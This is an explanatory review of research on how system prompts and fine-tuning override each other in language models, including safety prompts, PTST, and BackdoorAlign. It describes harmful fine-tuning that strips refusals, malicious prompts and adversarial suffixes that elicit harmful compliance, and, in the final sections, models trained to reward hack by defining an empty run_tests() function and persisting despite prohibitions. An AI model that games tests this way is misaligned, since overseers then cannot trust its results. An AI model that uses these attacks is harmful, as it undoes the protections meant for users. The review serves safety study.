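# Overriding trained behaviour with prompts, and prompted behaviour with training, in language models

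## What training and context each contribute to a model's behaviour

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers inside the network; training sets them, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is all the text the model receives as input at that moment, including instructions, examples, the user's question and whatever the model has already written in reply.

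Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour through both training and context. A company that wants its assistant to refuse to help with crimes can train it to do so or put an instruction ahead of every conversation, and many do both. The situation is more complicated when training and context conflict. For example, someone might fine-tune a safe model on harmful answers, and a later operator might try to restore the safe behaviour with an instruction. Or a user might write a prompt to elicit behaviour that the developer trained away.

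### How text reaches the model

Qwen3-4B is a small model with about four billion weights, which the Qwen team has published. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the team pre-trained it on roughly 36 trillion tokens, and its context can hold about 128,000. The context is far smaller than the training data, but anyone using the model can rewrite it in seconds.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long string of tokens. Software builds this string using a prompt template, which wraps every message in fixed text and special tokens. In the typical template described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each message has a role ("system", "user" or "assistant"), and special tokens mark where it begins and ends. The string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates the text that follows. The system prompt is the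 message in the system role. It comes before the conversation and contains instructions on how the model should behave, such as, in Lambert's example, to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate.

Templates work because developers put the training data in the same format. The markers would mean little to a model fresh from pre-training. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes an example in Qwen3 models, which normally write out their reasoning between a pair of tags before answering. If the software places an empty pair of tags at the start of the assistant's turn, the model skips the reasoning and answers directly. These few tokens have that effect only because the Qwen team trained the model to respond to them that way.

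A context can also contain demonstrations, or shots, which are example questions with answers for the model to imitate. Researchers call the resulting change of behaviour in-context learning. OpenAI made the technique famous with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 received tasks and demonstrations purely as text, "without any gradient updates or fine-tuning", and sometimes came close to systems that had been fine-tuned for the task. Because the demonstrations don't change the weights, their effect disappears when they are removed from the context.

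### What training changes

Pre-training produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering questions. Lambert shows the difference with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pre-trained, named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and other scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through further training, called post-training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training takes a few forms, which change the weights in rather different ways.

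Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pre-training, predicting the next token, on a much smaller set of example conversations. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss, so the model learns to answer prompts, not to produce them. This training raises the probability of the specific answers in the data. Lambert notes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, at least in style and in how it handles chat.

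Preference training works from comparisons. For each prompt there is a preferred answer and a rejected one, so the data also contain examples of what to avoid. In the classic recipe, developers train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then optimise the language model against its scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Write P(c) and P(r) for the probabilities that the model in training assigns to the chosen and the rejected answer, and P₀(c) and P₀(r) for those of a frozen copy from before training. DPO computes a margin

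m = β × [ln(P(c) / P₀(c)) − ln(P(r) / P₀(r))]

where β is a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The loss for the pair is −ln σ(m), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^−m), so it shrinks as the margin widens. Nothing here requires P(c) to go up. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected answer's by more, and that researchers suspect the freed probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the training data. Training against a behaviour in this way makes it rarer relative to one particular alternative, which is a weaker thing than deleting it.

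In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers during training. A reward model, or a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code, scores these answers, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring ones more probable. The developer therefore doesn't have to write the desired answers. However, training can also reinforce an unwanted habit when the scoring happens to favour it. A behaviour that never appears in the model's own answers is never scored, so it cannot be reinforced.

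### Dispositions and overrides

A disposition here means a model's stable tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of inputs, such as refusing harmful requests or agreeing with whatever the user believes. The term implies more stability than researchers have established. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), which covers dozens of models with both questionnaires and behavioural tasks, disputes much of what people have inferred from such profiles. Asking the model is not much help either, because a model may report a disposition in a questionnaire but not show it in its behaviour, as *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) points out.

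There is some evidence that a tendency can persist while the prompt changes. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) ran five language models under five system prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the resulting 25 combinations judge one another's answers for kindness. The prompt accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. This split understates the models' share a little, because Chang and colleagues define the prompt's share as the average spread within a single model, which includes cases where a prompt works on one model but not on another. Five prompts closer to each other in tone would presumably also have given the models a larger share. The model therefore had a noticeable effect on the scores, even though a few lines of prompt had a much larger one.

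The same study shows why measuring behaviour is safer than relying on self-descriptions. Under their default prompts, Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest kindness rating of the eight models but came third in the judged comparison, while Grok 4 gave itself full marks and came sixth.

Overriding a disposition means changing how often it shows, using context if training produced it or training if context did. Whether context can reverse what training instilled is a separate question from whether training can remove what a context elicits. An override by context lasts only while the text is present, and whoever controls the prompt can add or remove it. An override by training stays with the weights, but the developer has to apply it in advance, without knowing every context in which the model will be used. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a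 search among the behaviours a fixed model can produce, and fine-tuning as a change to which behaviours those are.

That paper also points out that people still run a fine-tuned model through a prompt. Nobody observes weights on their own. Even without a system prompt, the template and the user's message form a context, so a "trained disposition" is always measured under some context.

OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, which had its own system prompt and a reward that favoured answers with creature words. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many per response as other answers. The context therefore had a large effect, but during training the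 habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it.

OpenAI then changed both the training and the prompt. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, which could only help models it had yet to train. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt for its coding tool, Codex. It doesn't report how often the model mentioned goblins with and without that instruction, so the case shows why a developer would want each kind of override but provides little evidence of how well the prompt worked.

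### Harmful requests under two opposite prompts

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing the released Qwen3-4B with a copy fine-tuned, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. Both models were tested with no system prompt, a safety prompt and a malicious prompt. In the first condition, this model's template contains no system message at all. The safety prompt described a harmless assistant and asked for a one-word reply, REFUSE if the request would meaningfully facilitate harm and ACCEPT otherwise. The malicious prompt described a harmful AI that should always reply ACCEPT. The figures are the share of harmful requests accepted.

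| Model | No system prompt | Safety prompt | Malicious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B as released | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to accept | 100.0% | 26.2% | 100.0% |

The safety prompt undid most of the effect of fine-tuning, cutting the model's acceptance rate from 100% to 26.2%, but it did not restore the 0% rate from before fine-tuning. The malicious prompt also overrode training only partly. With it, the released model accepted 76.1% of the requests and refused the other 23.9%, even though the prompt did not allow refusals.

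Zhao and colleagues call the released model untrained, which is true only in that they had not yet fine-tuned it. The Qwen team had already post-trained it on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. Its refusals therefore very probably came from training too, and in both results context was working against training. About a quarter of the trained behaviour survived in each. Zhao and colleagues took the surviving behaviour as a hint that a single default persona influences the model's answers under every prompt.

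The two quarters do not show that the dispositions were equally strong. The prompts are not exact opposites, since one requires a judgement about harm and the other a blanket yes. The fine-tuned copy may have accepted some requests under the safety prompt because fine-tuning had shifted what it classed as harmful, rather than because it disregarded the instruction. The released model refused every time under the same prompt, so the requests were clear enough. Replying ACCEPT to a request is also very different from carrying it out. Without a system prompt there is no instruction to answer in one word, so the first column may not measure quite the same thing as the others. These results come from one small model and one wording of each prompt.

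Two of the cells are uninformative for a different reason. The released model stayed at 0% under the safety prompt, and the fine-tuned copy stayed at 100% under the malicious prompt. This doesn't show that either prompt was weak, because each rate was already at its limit. This is called a floor effect at the bottom of the scale and a ceiling effect at the top. It is a constant problem in this kind of research because thorough training tends to push behaviour towards one extreme or the other.

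Percentages have a related defect close to the extremes. Going from 99% to 99.9% looks like almost no change, yet the exceptions have become ten times rarer. Log odds bring such differences out. If p is the probability of a behaviour, its log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the behaviour occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A rate of 50% gives 0, 73% gives about +1, 88% about +2 and 95% about +3, with the same values in the negative for 27%, 12% and 5%. A move from 50% to 91% and a move from 99% to 99.9% both multiply the odds by ten, and so both add about 2.3. The scale is also the one on which the Bayesian reading of prompting adds up evidence.

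In log odds, the fine-tuned model's 26.2% under the safety prompt is about −1.0, and the released model's 76.1% under the malicious prompt is about +1.2. The other four cells have no finite value, because 0% requires the logarithm of zero and 100% requires division by zero. The true rates are probably not exactly 0% or 100%. A model that accepts none of 100 harmful requests could easily have a true acceptance rate of up to 3%, or −3.5 in log odds; with 1,000 requests the limit would be about 0.3%, or −5.8. The table of results doesn't give the number of requests, so we can't tell how extreme the log odds in these four cells are.

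The experiment therefore cannot show how strongly either prompt acted. If the fine-tuned copy's true acceptance rate without a system prompt was 99%, the safety prompt shifted the log odds by 5.6. If the true rate was 99.9%, the shift was 7.9, even though the two rates differ by less than one percentage point. Measuring the size of an override requires conditions in which the behaviour occurs sometimes but not always, both with and without the prompt.

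## Safety prompts added after fine-tuning

Companies often build a chatbot for a particular job, such as medical consultations or database queries, by fine-tuning an existing chat model on examples of that job. The examples usually contain nothing dangerous, but fine-tuning on them can still make the model refuse considerably fewer harmful requests, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After one pass through Alpaca, the share of replies graded 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning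 on Dolly raised the shares to 23.9% and 12.1%.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training as its weights change, or that practice at being helpful may make it less cautious. The loss of safety seems to come mainly from content that is new to the model, rather than from the fine-tuning procedure itself. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on questions from Alpaca and Dolly, using either human-written answers or the model's own. Training on its own answers reduced the model's safety far less, although the questions and the procedure were the same.

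It is a mistake to include a safety prompt in the fine-tuning data, even if the developer plans to deploy the model with that prompt. Developers commonly use the same prompt in fine-tuning and deployment because a model tends to perform best on inputs that look like its training data. Qi and colleagues also used the same system prompt in fine-tuning and testing, but they did so to ensure that a change of prompt could not explain their results.

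### Pure Tuning, Safe Testing

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one only when the model is deployed. They call this Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST). In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with no obvious connection to safety. They repeated the fine-tuning with different prompt templates, tested each resulting model under every template, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

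The plain template contains little more than the special tokens that mark a user's message in Llama 2. The Alpaca template adds a general instruction to complete the task, with no mention of safety. The safety prompt, which Meta recommended for Llama 2, describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant and rules out harmful, unethical or illegal content. Self-Reminder puts a short appeal to be responsible before and after the user's question. In-context Defense uses a single demonstration instead of an instruction, in which a user asks for a tutorial on making a bomb and the assistant declines.

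To test safety, Lyu and colleagues wrote DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plainly worded requests for malware, illegal drugs, phishing messages and disinformation. They chose these four categories because fine-tuned models had failed on them most often, so attack success rates are higher than they would be for an average harmful request. An attack succeeds if GPT-4 gives the reply the highest harmfulness grade. The model fine-tuned and tested with the plain template had an attack success rate of 11.00% on DirectHarm4, compared with 0.26% on AdvBench, an older and broader set of 520 requests.

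| Template in fine-tuning | Tested with plain | Tested with Alpaca | Tested with safety prompt | Tested with Self-Reminder | Tested with In-context Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% |
| Alpaca | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% | 0.83% | 1.25% |
| Safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% | 6.92% | 1.58% |
| Self-Reminder | 12.42% | 40.25% | 10.08% | 21.50% | 3.08% |
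| In-context Defense | 19.17% | 30.25% | 5.33% | 3.00% | 27.58% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.75% with the plain template and 0.00% with the safety prompt. After fine-tuning, using the safety prompt throughout gave a rate of 18.08%, higher than the 11.00% from never using it. PTST gave 1.08%. Self-Reminder and In-context Defense showed the same pattern. With each defense, the rate stayed below 1% when the model had been fine-tuned with the plain template, but exceeded 20% when the defense had also been used during fine-tuning.

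PTST lowered accuracy somewhat. The fine-tuned model solved 33.39% of the maths problems with the plain template throughout, 33.51% with the safety prompt throughout and 30.00% under PTST. The original model had solved 20.32% with the plain template, so PTST kept about three quarters of the improvement. With Self-Reminder in place of Meta's prompt, accuracy was 31.26%.

A developer could also limit the damage by fine-tuning for less time. Lyu and colleagues tested this by measuring accuracy and safety at several points during training. When training and testing used the same template, accuracy and attack success both generally rose as training continued, so stopping early made the model safer but less accurate. Under PTST, the attack success rate stayed low throughout.

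### Why the same prompt can protect or fail

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each answer in the data, given the prompt before it. If the safety prompt is in the data, every example shows a direct answer after it. None of the maths problems calls for a refusal, so the loss doesn't reward the model for keeping the connection between the safety prompt and refusing. The updates can weaken that connection and make the model more likely to answer whatever comes next. If the data contain only the plain template, the model learns to answer directly after that template. This tendency carries over only partly to prompts of a different form, so the safety prompt keeps most of its original effect.

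The grid supports this account. Adding the safety prompt lowered the attack success rate from 11.00% to 1.08% (−2.4 in log odds) for the model fine-tuned with the plain template, but raised it from 6.83% to 18.08% (+1.1 in log odds) for the model fine-tuned with the safety prompt. Deleting the safety prompt would therefore have made the second model safer. The prompt had become a cue for the behaviour learned in fine-tuning, much like the triggers that training can create from other prompts.

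Using a different template for testing than for training only helps reliably if the new template also gives the model a reason to refuse. The model fine-tuned with the plain template became less safe when Lyu and colleagues tested it with the Alpaca template, going from 11.00% to 20.50%.

Using a new safety prompt after fine-tuning is also not quite enough. The model fine-tuned with Meta's safety prompt still had a rate of 6.92% with Self-Reminder, against 0.17% for the model fine-tuned with the plain template. Lyu and colleagues found similar damage when they switched from Meta's prompt to a shortened version of it, or to the two-sentence prompt of another model family. In-context Defense held up better, at 1.58%. It uses a demonstration, while the other prompts use instructions, so the damage may spread mostly to prompts that resemble the one in the training data, but this is only a guess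 based on a few prompts.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, report a related effect in Llama-3.1-8B. When words that normally provoke refusals always appeared in the same place in harmless training questions, the model learned to discount them there but still refused most harmful requests. A safety prompt also occupies the same place in every training example, so a model could learn to discount it too. This would explain why the prompt stops protecting, but not why Llama 2 became more harmful with the prompt than without it. For that to happen, the prompt must also have acted as a cue to comply.

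Lyu and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism well. They suggest that models can combine what they learned under one template with the safety constraints in another, but this describes the result more than it explains it. They also point out that PTST is not entirely new. Meta had Llama 2 produce safe answers under safety prompts, trained it partly on those answers with the prompts removed, and then evaluated it with a safety prompt added.

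### Other models, tasks and requests

Lyu and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo and with Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI. The table below gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 without and with Meta's safety prompt, followed by the change in log odds.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned with the plain template | Fine-tuned with the safety prompt |
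|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2.75% to 0.00% | 11.00% to 1.08% (−2.4) | 6.83% to 18.08% (+1.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.25% to 0.75% (−3.9) | 22.75% to 4.50% (−1.8) | 36.25% to 27.00% (−0.4) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 50.00% to 4.50% (−3.1) | 77.25% to 19.00% (−2.7) | 74.00% to 48.00% (−1.1) |

In all three models, the safety prompt worked much better if it had not been in the fine-tuning data. A prompt that had been in the data made Llama more harmful, but still helped a little in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral. The evidence that including a prompt in fine-tuning weakens its protection is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes the prompt harmful.

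PTST never fully restored the original level of safety. With the safety prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies rose from 0.75% before fine-tuning to 4.50% after it, and Mistral's rose from 4.50% to 19.00%. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is odd because maths training made the model slightly safer when there was no safety prompt, so the only damage was a weaker response to the prompt. How much the response weakened is uncertain, since 0.75% of 400 requests is three replies, and Lyu and colleagues report repeated fine-tuning runs only for the main Llama experiment.

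Mistral was safer when its fine-tuning data looked less like a chat. Lyu and colleagues also fine-tuned it with a bare question-and-answer format that left out the chat tokens. With the safety prompt, its attack success rate was then 5.75%, close to the original 4.50%. Its maths accuracy was 49.36%, against 51.55% for the model fine-tuned with the plain chat template. The same format worked less well for Llama. It reduced attack success to 0.42%, but accuracy fell to 23.76%, which removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

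How much fine-tuning weakens safety depends on the task. To make a medical chatbot, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and physicians. The attack success rate was 3.05% with the plain template throughout, 3.75% with the safety prompt throughout and 1.50% under PTST. The original model's rate was 4.50% with the plain template, so this training did little harm to its safety. Fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a large set of questions with worked reasoning, did much more damage. The attack success rate was 36.25% with the plain template throughout, 21.50% with the safety prompt throughout and 2.50% under PTST. PTST did not reduce accuracy on a set of easy science questions, where the OpenOrca model answered 66.04% correctly, compared with 65.74% with the plain template throughout and 52.95% with the safety prompt throughout. The OpenOrca results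 come from a single run.

A more familiar remedy is to mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests with safe replies, into the fine-tuning data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 of them to the maths problems. The attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell to 0.25% when they used the plain template for both fine-tuning and testing, and to 2.50% when they used the safety prompt for both, which left little for PTST to improve. But most of the safety examples were short, direct commands, like the requests in DirectHarm4.

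To test less familiar requests, Lyu and colleagues wrote GSM-Danger, a set of 100 prompts that begin like a school maths problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous, such as drunk driving. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, the model complied with 38% of these prompts after maths training alone and with 12% when the training included safety examples. With the plain template in both, the rates were 22% and 14%. Under PTST they were 5% and 4%, compared with 0% for the original model with the safety prompt. Safety examples therefore seem to protect best against requests that resemble them, and a safety prompt kept out of training seems to protect against some of the others. These results come from single runs on 100 variants of essentially one request, so the difference between 12% and 4% is eight replies.

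PTST offered less protection against deliberate attacks. Lyu and colleagues appended strings of characters to harmful requests, using strings that other researchers had optimised to defeat Llama 2's refusals. The maths-trained model complied with 36.67% of these requests with the plain template throughout and 15.00% under PTST. The original model complied with 2.00% with the safety prompt.

Safety prompts also have drawbacks that maths accuracy doesn't fully measure. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making a model safer without training it, using four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. Methods that changed only the input tended to reduce unsafe replies, but they also made the models refuse more harmless requests, and could make them less truthful and more biased. The study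 used models as released, so these drawbacks may differ after fine-tuning. Meta removed the safety prompt from Llama 2's default settings after release, giving up some safety for helpfulness. Lyu and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, adding the prompt cut Llama's maths accuracy from 20.32% to 6.52%, which may help explain Meta's decision.

### When the data teach compliance

The maths problems contained no harmful requests, so any increase in compliance with such requests was a side effect of learning something else. Fine-tuning a model on harmful requests and answers that fulfil them trains compliance directly, because each example raises the probability of an answer that the original model would have refused to give.

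Fine-tuning on very little data can weaken a model's safety training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised the share of replies with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8%, at a cost of less than $0.20. The same ten examples raised Llama's share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and a hundred raised it to 80.0%. Fine-tuning Llama on all of Alpaca, which has many thousands of examples, raised it only to 16.1%.

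Newer models show the same order. *Safety Offset Learning* compares harmless and harmful fine-tuning data on AdvBench, with replies graded from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 1.13 after training on ordinary instructions and 4.64 after training on harmful data, while Qwen3-4B averaged 1.00 and 4.59. The ordinary instructions, taken from a cleaned version of Alpaca, did almost no damage on this test, perhaps because there were only 1,000 of them. Other harmless data can do more damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that maths training substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, though less than harmful training did. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests a range of models under different kinds of fine-tuning, also finds that harmless data raise harmfulness while barely reducing the models' abilities.

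In practice, fine-tuning data may mix harmless and harmful examples. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on maths, sentiment classification or code made attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral succeed more often, and that the success rate rose further when the data included some harmful examples.

A dataset can also teach compliance without containing anything harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten innocuous examples in which the model plays an absolutely obedient agent, under a system prompt that describes this character. Before fine-tuning, neither GPT-3.5 Turbo nor Llama gave any reply with the worst grade under that prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave such replies to 87.3% of the harmful instructions after ten passes through the examples, and Llama to 72.1% after five. Whether the text is harmful therefore matters less than whether the examples train the model to comply where it would otherwise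 have refused, as *Safety Offset Learning* also argues.

A safety prompt would be expected to be less effective after training on harmful data than after training on maths data. Maths training weakens the model's habit of refusing harmful requests only as a side effect, and the prompt can reinforce what remains of it, whereas training on harmful data rewards the behaviour that the prompt has to counteract. In the acceptance experiment with Qwen3-4B, which used harmful data, acceptance was still 26.2% with the safety prompt, far above the 1.08% that Lyu and colleagues found after maths training. The two tests measured different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is in the expected direction.

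The Qwen result also matters because Lyu and colleagues tested only models from 2023. It suggests that a safety prompt left out of training can still have a strong effect in a newer model. However, it doesn't test whether the same prompt would have failed if it had been in the training data. There is much stronger evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals in newer models than that PTST restores them.

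### Training a secret safety prompt into the model

When fine-tuning is sold as a service, the customer uploads the data, but the company runs the training and controls the system prompt while the model is in use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, use this control to plant a backdoor that makes the model safer. Later papers call the method BackdoorAlign.

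The company adds a few safety examples to the customer's data and puts a secret prompt before each safety example, leaving the customer's own examples unchanged. In the combined data, refusals always follow the secret prompt and any harmful answers appear without it, so the model learns to refuse harmful requests when the secret prompt is present. Once the model is in use, the company places the secret prompt before every conversation. Wang and colleagues made the secret prompt from 150 random tokens, partly so that customers could not guess it and include it in their own harmful examples.

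In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, and every reply without a refusal phrase was counted as a successful attack. This criterion is looser than requiring GPT-4's highest grade, so the attack success rates are not comparable with those for PTST.

| Defence | Secret prompt in testing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 94.91% |
| 11 ordinary safety examples | No | 34.91% |
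| 11 ordinary safety examples | Yes | 33.09% |
| 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | No | 26.18% |
| 11 safety examples with the secret prompt | Yes | 3.64% |

The original model had a rate of 3.27%, so the full method restored nearly all of its safety. Most of that repair, measured in log odds, did not depend on the secret prompt. Without the prompt, the model trained on the 11 marked examples had a rate of 26.18%, which is 4.0 lower in log odds than with no defence. Adding the prompt lowered the log odds by another 2.2, turning a model that often complied into one that rarely did.

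The secret prompt had almost no effect on a model that had not trained on it (34.91% versus 33.09%). This is unsurprising, because random tokens have no meaning to a model until it trains on them. We can't infer from this result how well a safety prompt in ordinary words would work after harmful fine-tuning if the model had never trained on that prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tried ordinary words as the secret prompt. When they used Llama 2's default system prompt, the attack success rate was 7.64%. This appears to conflict with the maths experiment, where training on Meta's safety prompt made it ineffective. The results differ because the prompt always came before a direct answer in the maths data, whereas Wang and colleagues used it only before refusals. A safety prompt can remain effective after fine-tuning, or even become more effective, as long as the training examples that contain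 it show the model behaving safely.

The method also helped GPT-3.5 Turbo. It cut the attack success rate from 75.64% without a defence to 14.91%, compared with 60.00% for ordinary safety examples. In a more realistic test, Wang and colleagues mixed the 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of a useful task and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture. BackdoorAlign cut the rate from 72.00% to 10.55% when the task was summarising dialogues, and from 55.64% to 6.91% when the task was writing database queries. Performance on the tasks fell only slightly.

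Other researchers have had less consistent results with BackdoorAlign. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own defence on four models. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 900 from a news classification task and 100 harmful, and used a separate model to judge whether replies to new harmful requests were unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe replies with ordinary fine-tuning | Unsafe replies with BackdoorAlign |
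|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.60% | 16.40% |
| Llama-3-8B | 73.60% | 30.80% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.20% | 8.40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.00% | 7.20% |

BackdoorAlign clearly helped the three newer models but made almost no difference to Llama 2, the model on which Wang and colleagues had reported their best results. Its effect also depended on the task. When Yang and colleagues replaced news classification with maths problems, the share of unsafe replies from Llama 2 fell only from 56.00% to 38.80%, but with sentiment classification it fell from 48.00% to 7.20%. When they took the harmful examples from AdvBench instead, BackdoorAlign raised the share slightly, from 11.20% to 16.00%. They also found that the method worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, which may account for some of the uneven results. These figures may understate what BackdoorAlign can do, because researchers promoting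 a rival defence have little incentive to tune it carefully.

The AsFT defence needs no special prompt. It takes the difference between the chat model's weights and those of the same model before safety training, and during fine-tuning it penalises changes that do not lie along that difference. Unsafe replies fell to 4.00% for Llama 2 and 15.20% for Llama 3. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing models that have already lost some of their refusals by copying a pattern associated with refusing from the original model's weights into the fine-tuned model. Both methods require access to the weights, whereas an operator can add a safety prompt to a model that someone else has trained and hosts.

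## Instructions that forbid a trained habit

Prompts can forbid one particular habit as well as call for good conduct in general, as a safety prompt does. Much of the evidence on such prohibitions concerns reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning can produce this habit unintentionally, since it rewards answers that exploit such flaws.

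### Cheating on programming problems

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They used a setup from *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) whose grader has a deliberate flaw. Each problem ends with a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the grader uses the model's version instead of its own. An empty function raises no errors, so even a wrong solution gets full marks.

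The training algorithm samples 16 answers to each problem and compares their rewards. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, an answer earned 3 points for passing either the real tests or its own, plus 0.5 for code that compiled. If all 16 answers to a hard problem are wrong but one contains an empty run_tests(), that one earns 3.5 points and the others at most 0.5, so the update makes it more probable. According to *Steering RL Training*, the original model tried this in only 0.09% of its answers, which at 256 answers per update is one attempt every four or five updates. The model still learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 updates, and by the end of training it cheated 79% of the time.

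Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a prompt that described an expert Python programmer, then tested it on 150 new problems under four prompts. The anti-hack prompt included an instruction to solve problems normally and the sentence "Do not resort to reward hacking." Before training, the model never cheated under any of these prompts. The table shows results after training, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for cheating. The last column is calculated from the other two.

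| System prompt in testing | Correct | Cheating | Cheating as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 45.4% | 49.8% ± 7.8 | 91% |
| None | 43.3% | 41.8% ± 6.2 | 74% |
| Helpful assistant | 43.3% | 54.7% ± 7.2 | 96% |
| Anti-hack | 44.0% | 53.6% ± 8.7 | 96% |

The cheating rate was slightly higher with the prohibition than with the training prompt. The difference is well within the spread between runs, so it doesn't show that the prohibition backfired. Three runs could also be too few to detect a reduction of a few points. But there is no sign of an effect like that of the safety prompt, which undid most of the same model's fine-tuning to accept harmful requests.

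A cheating rate of about 50% understates the habit, because Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as cheating only if its solution was also wrong. A correct solution with an empty run_tests() didn't count. (In *Steering RL Training*, another 14% of answers were correct but defined the function anyway.) Under the anti-hack prompt, 44.0% of answers were correct, 53.6% were cheating, and only 2.4% were wrong without a successful exploit. The model therefore cheated almost every time it failed to solve the problem, despite the instruction.

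The rate was lowest with no system prompt. The habit may have depended a little on the training prompt, but the other three prompts also included instructions for formatting code, and the lack of those instructions could explain some of the difference. None of these runs used a remedy for the cheating. Zhao and colleagues also found that persona-preserving regularization, which penalizes changes to the model's default behaviour during training, almost eliminated the cheating.

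### Prohibitions during training

Zhao and colleagues tested the anti-hack prompt on a model that had not seen it in training. A developer might hope to get better results by including the prohibition from the start of training, so that the model never learns to cheat.

According to Zhao and colleagues, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking in models trained at Anthropic can persist under prompts that explicitly prohibit it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used five prompts from the 2025 study to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Each prompt described three ways to fool the tests. One then asked the model to cheat, as in inoculation prompting, one allowed cheating, one made no comment, and two forbade it. One of the two that forbade cheating added that only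 dangerously misaligned AIs would do such things.

All four models learned to cheat, and the prohibitions only delayed the habit and modestly reduced it. The programming problems were so hard that the models solved almost none of them honestly, so obeying the prohibition earned almost no reward. Nearly every answer that passed was a cheat, and each successful cheat led to an update that made the model more likely to cheat even after reading the prohibition. Something similar happened to safety prompts that Lyu and colleagues included in their maths data.

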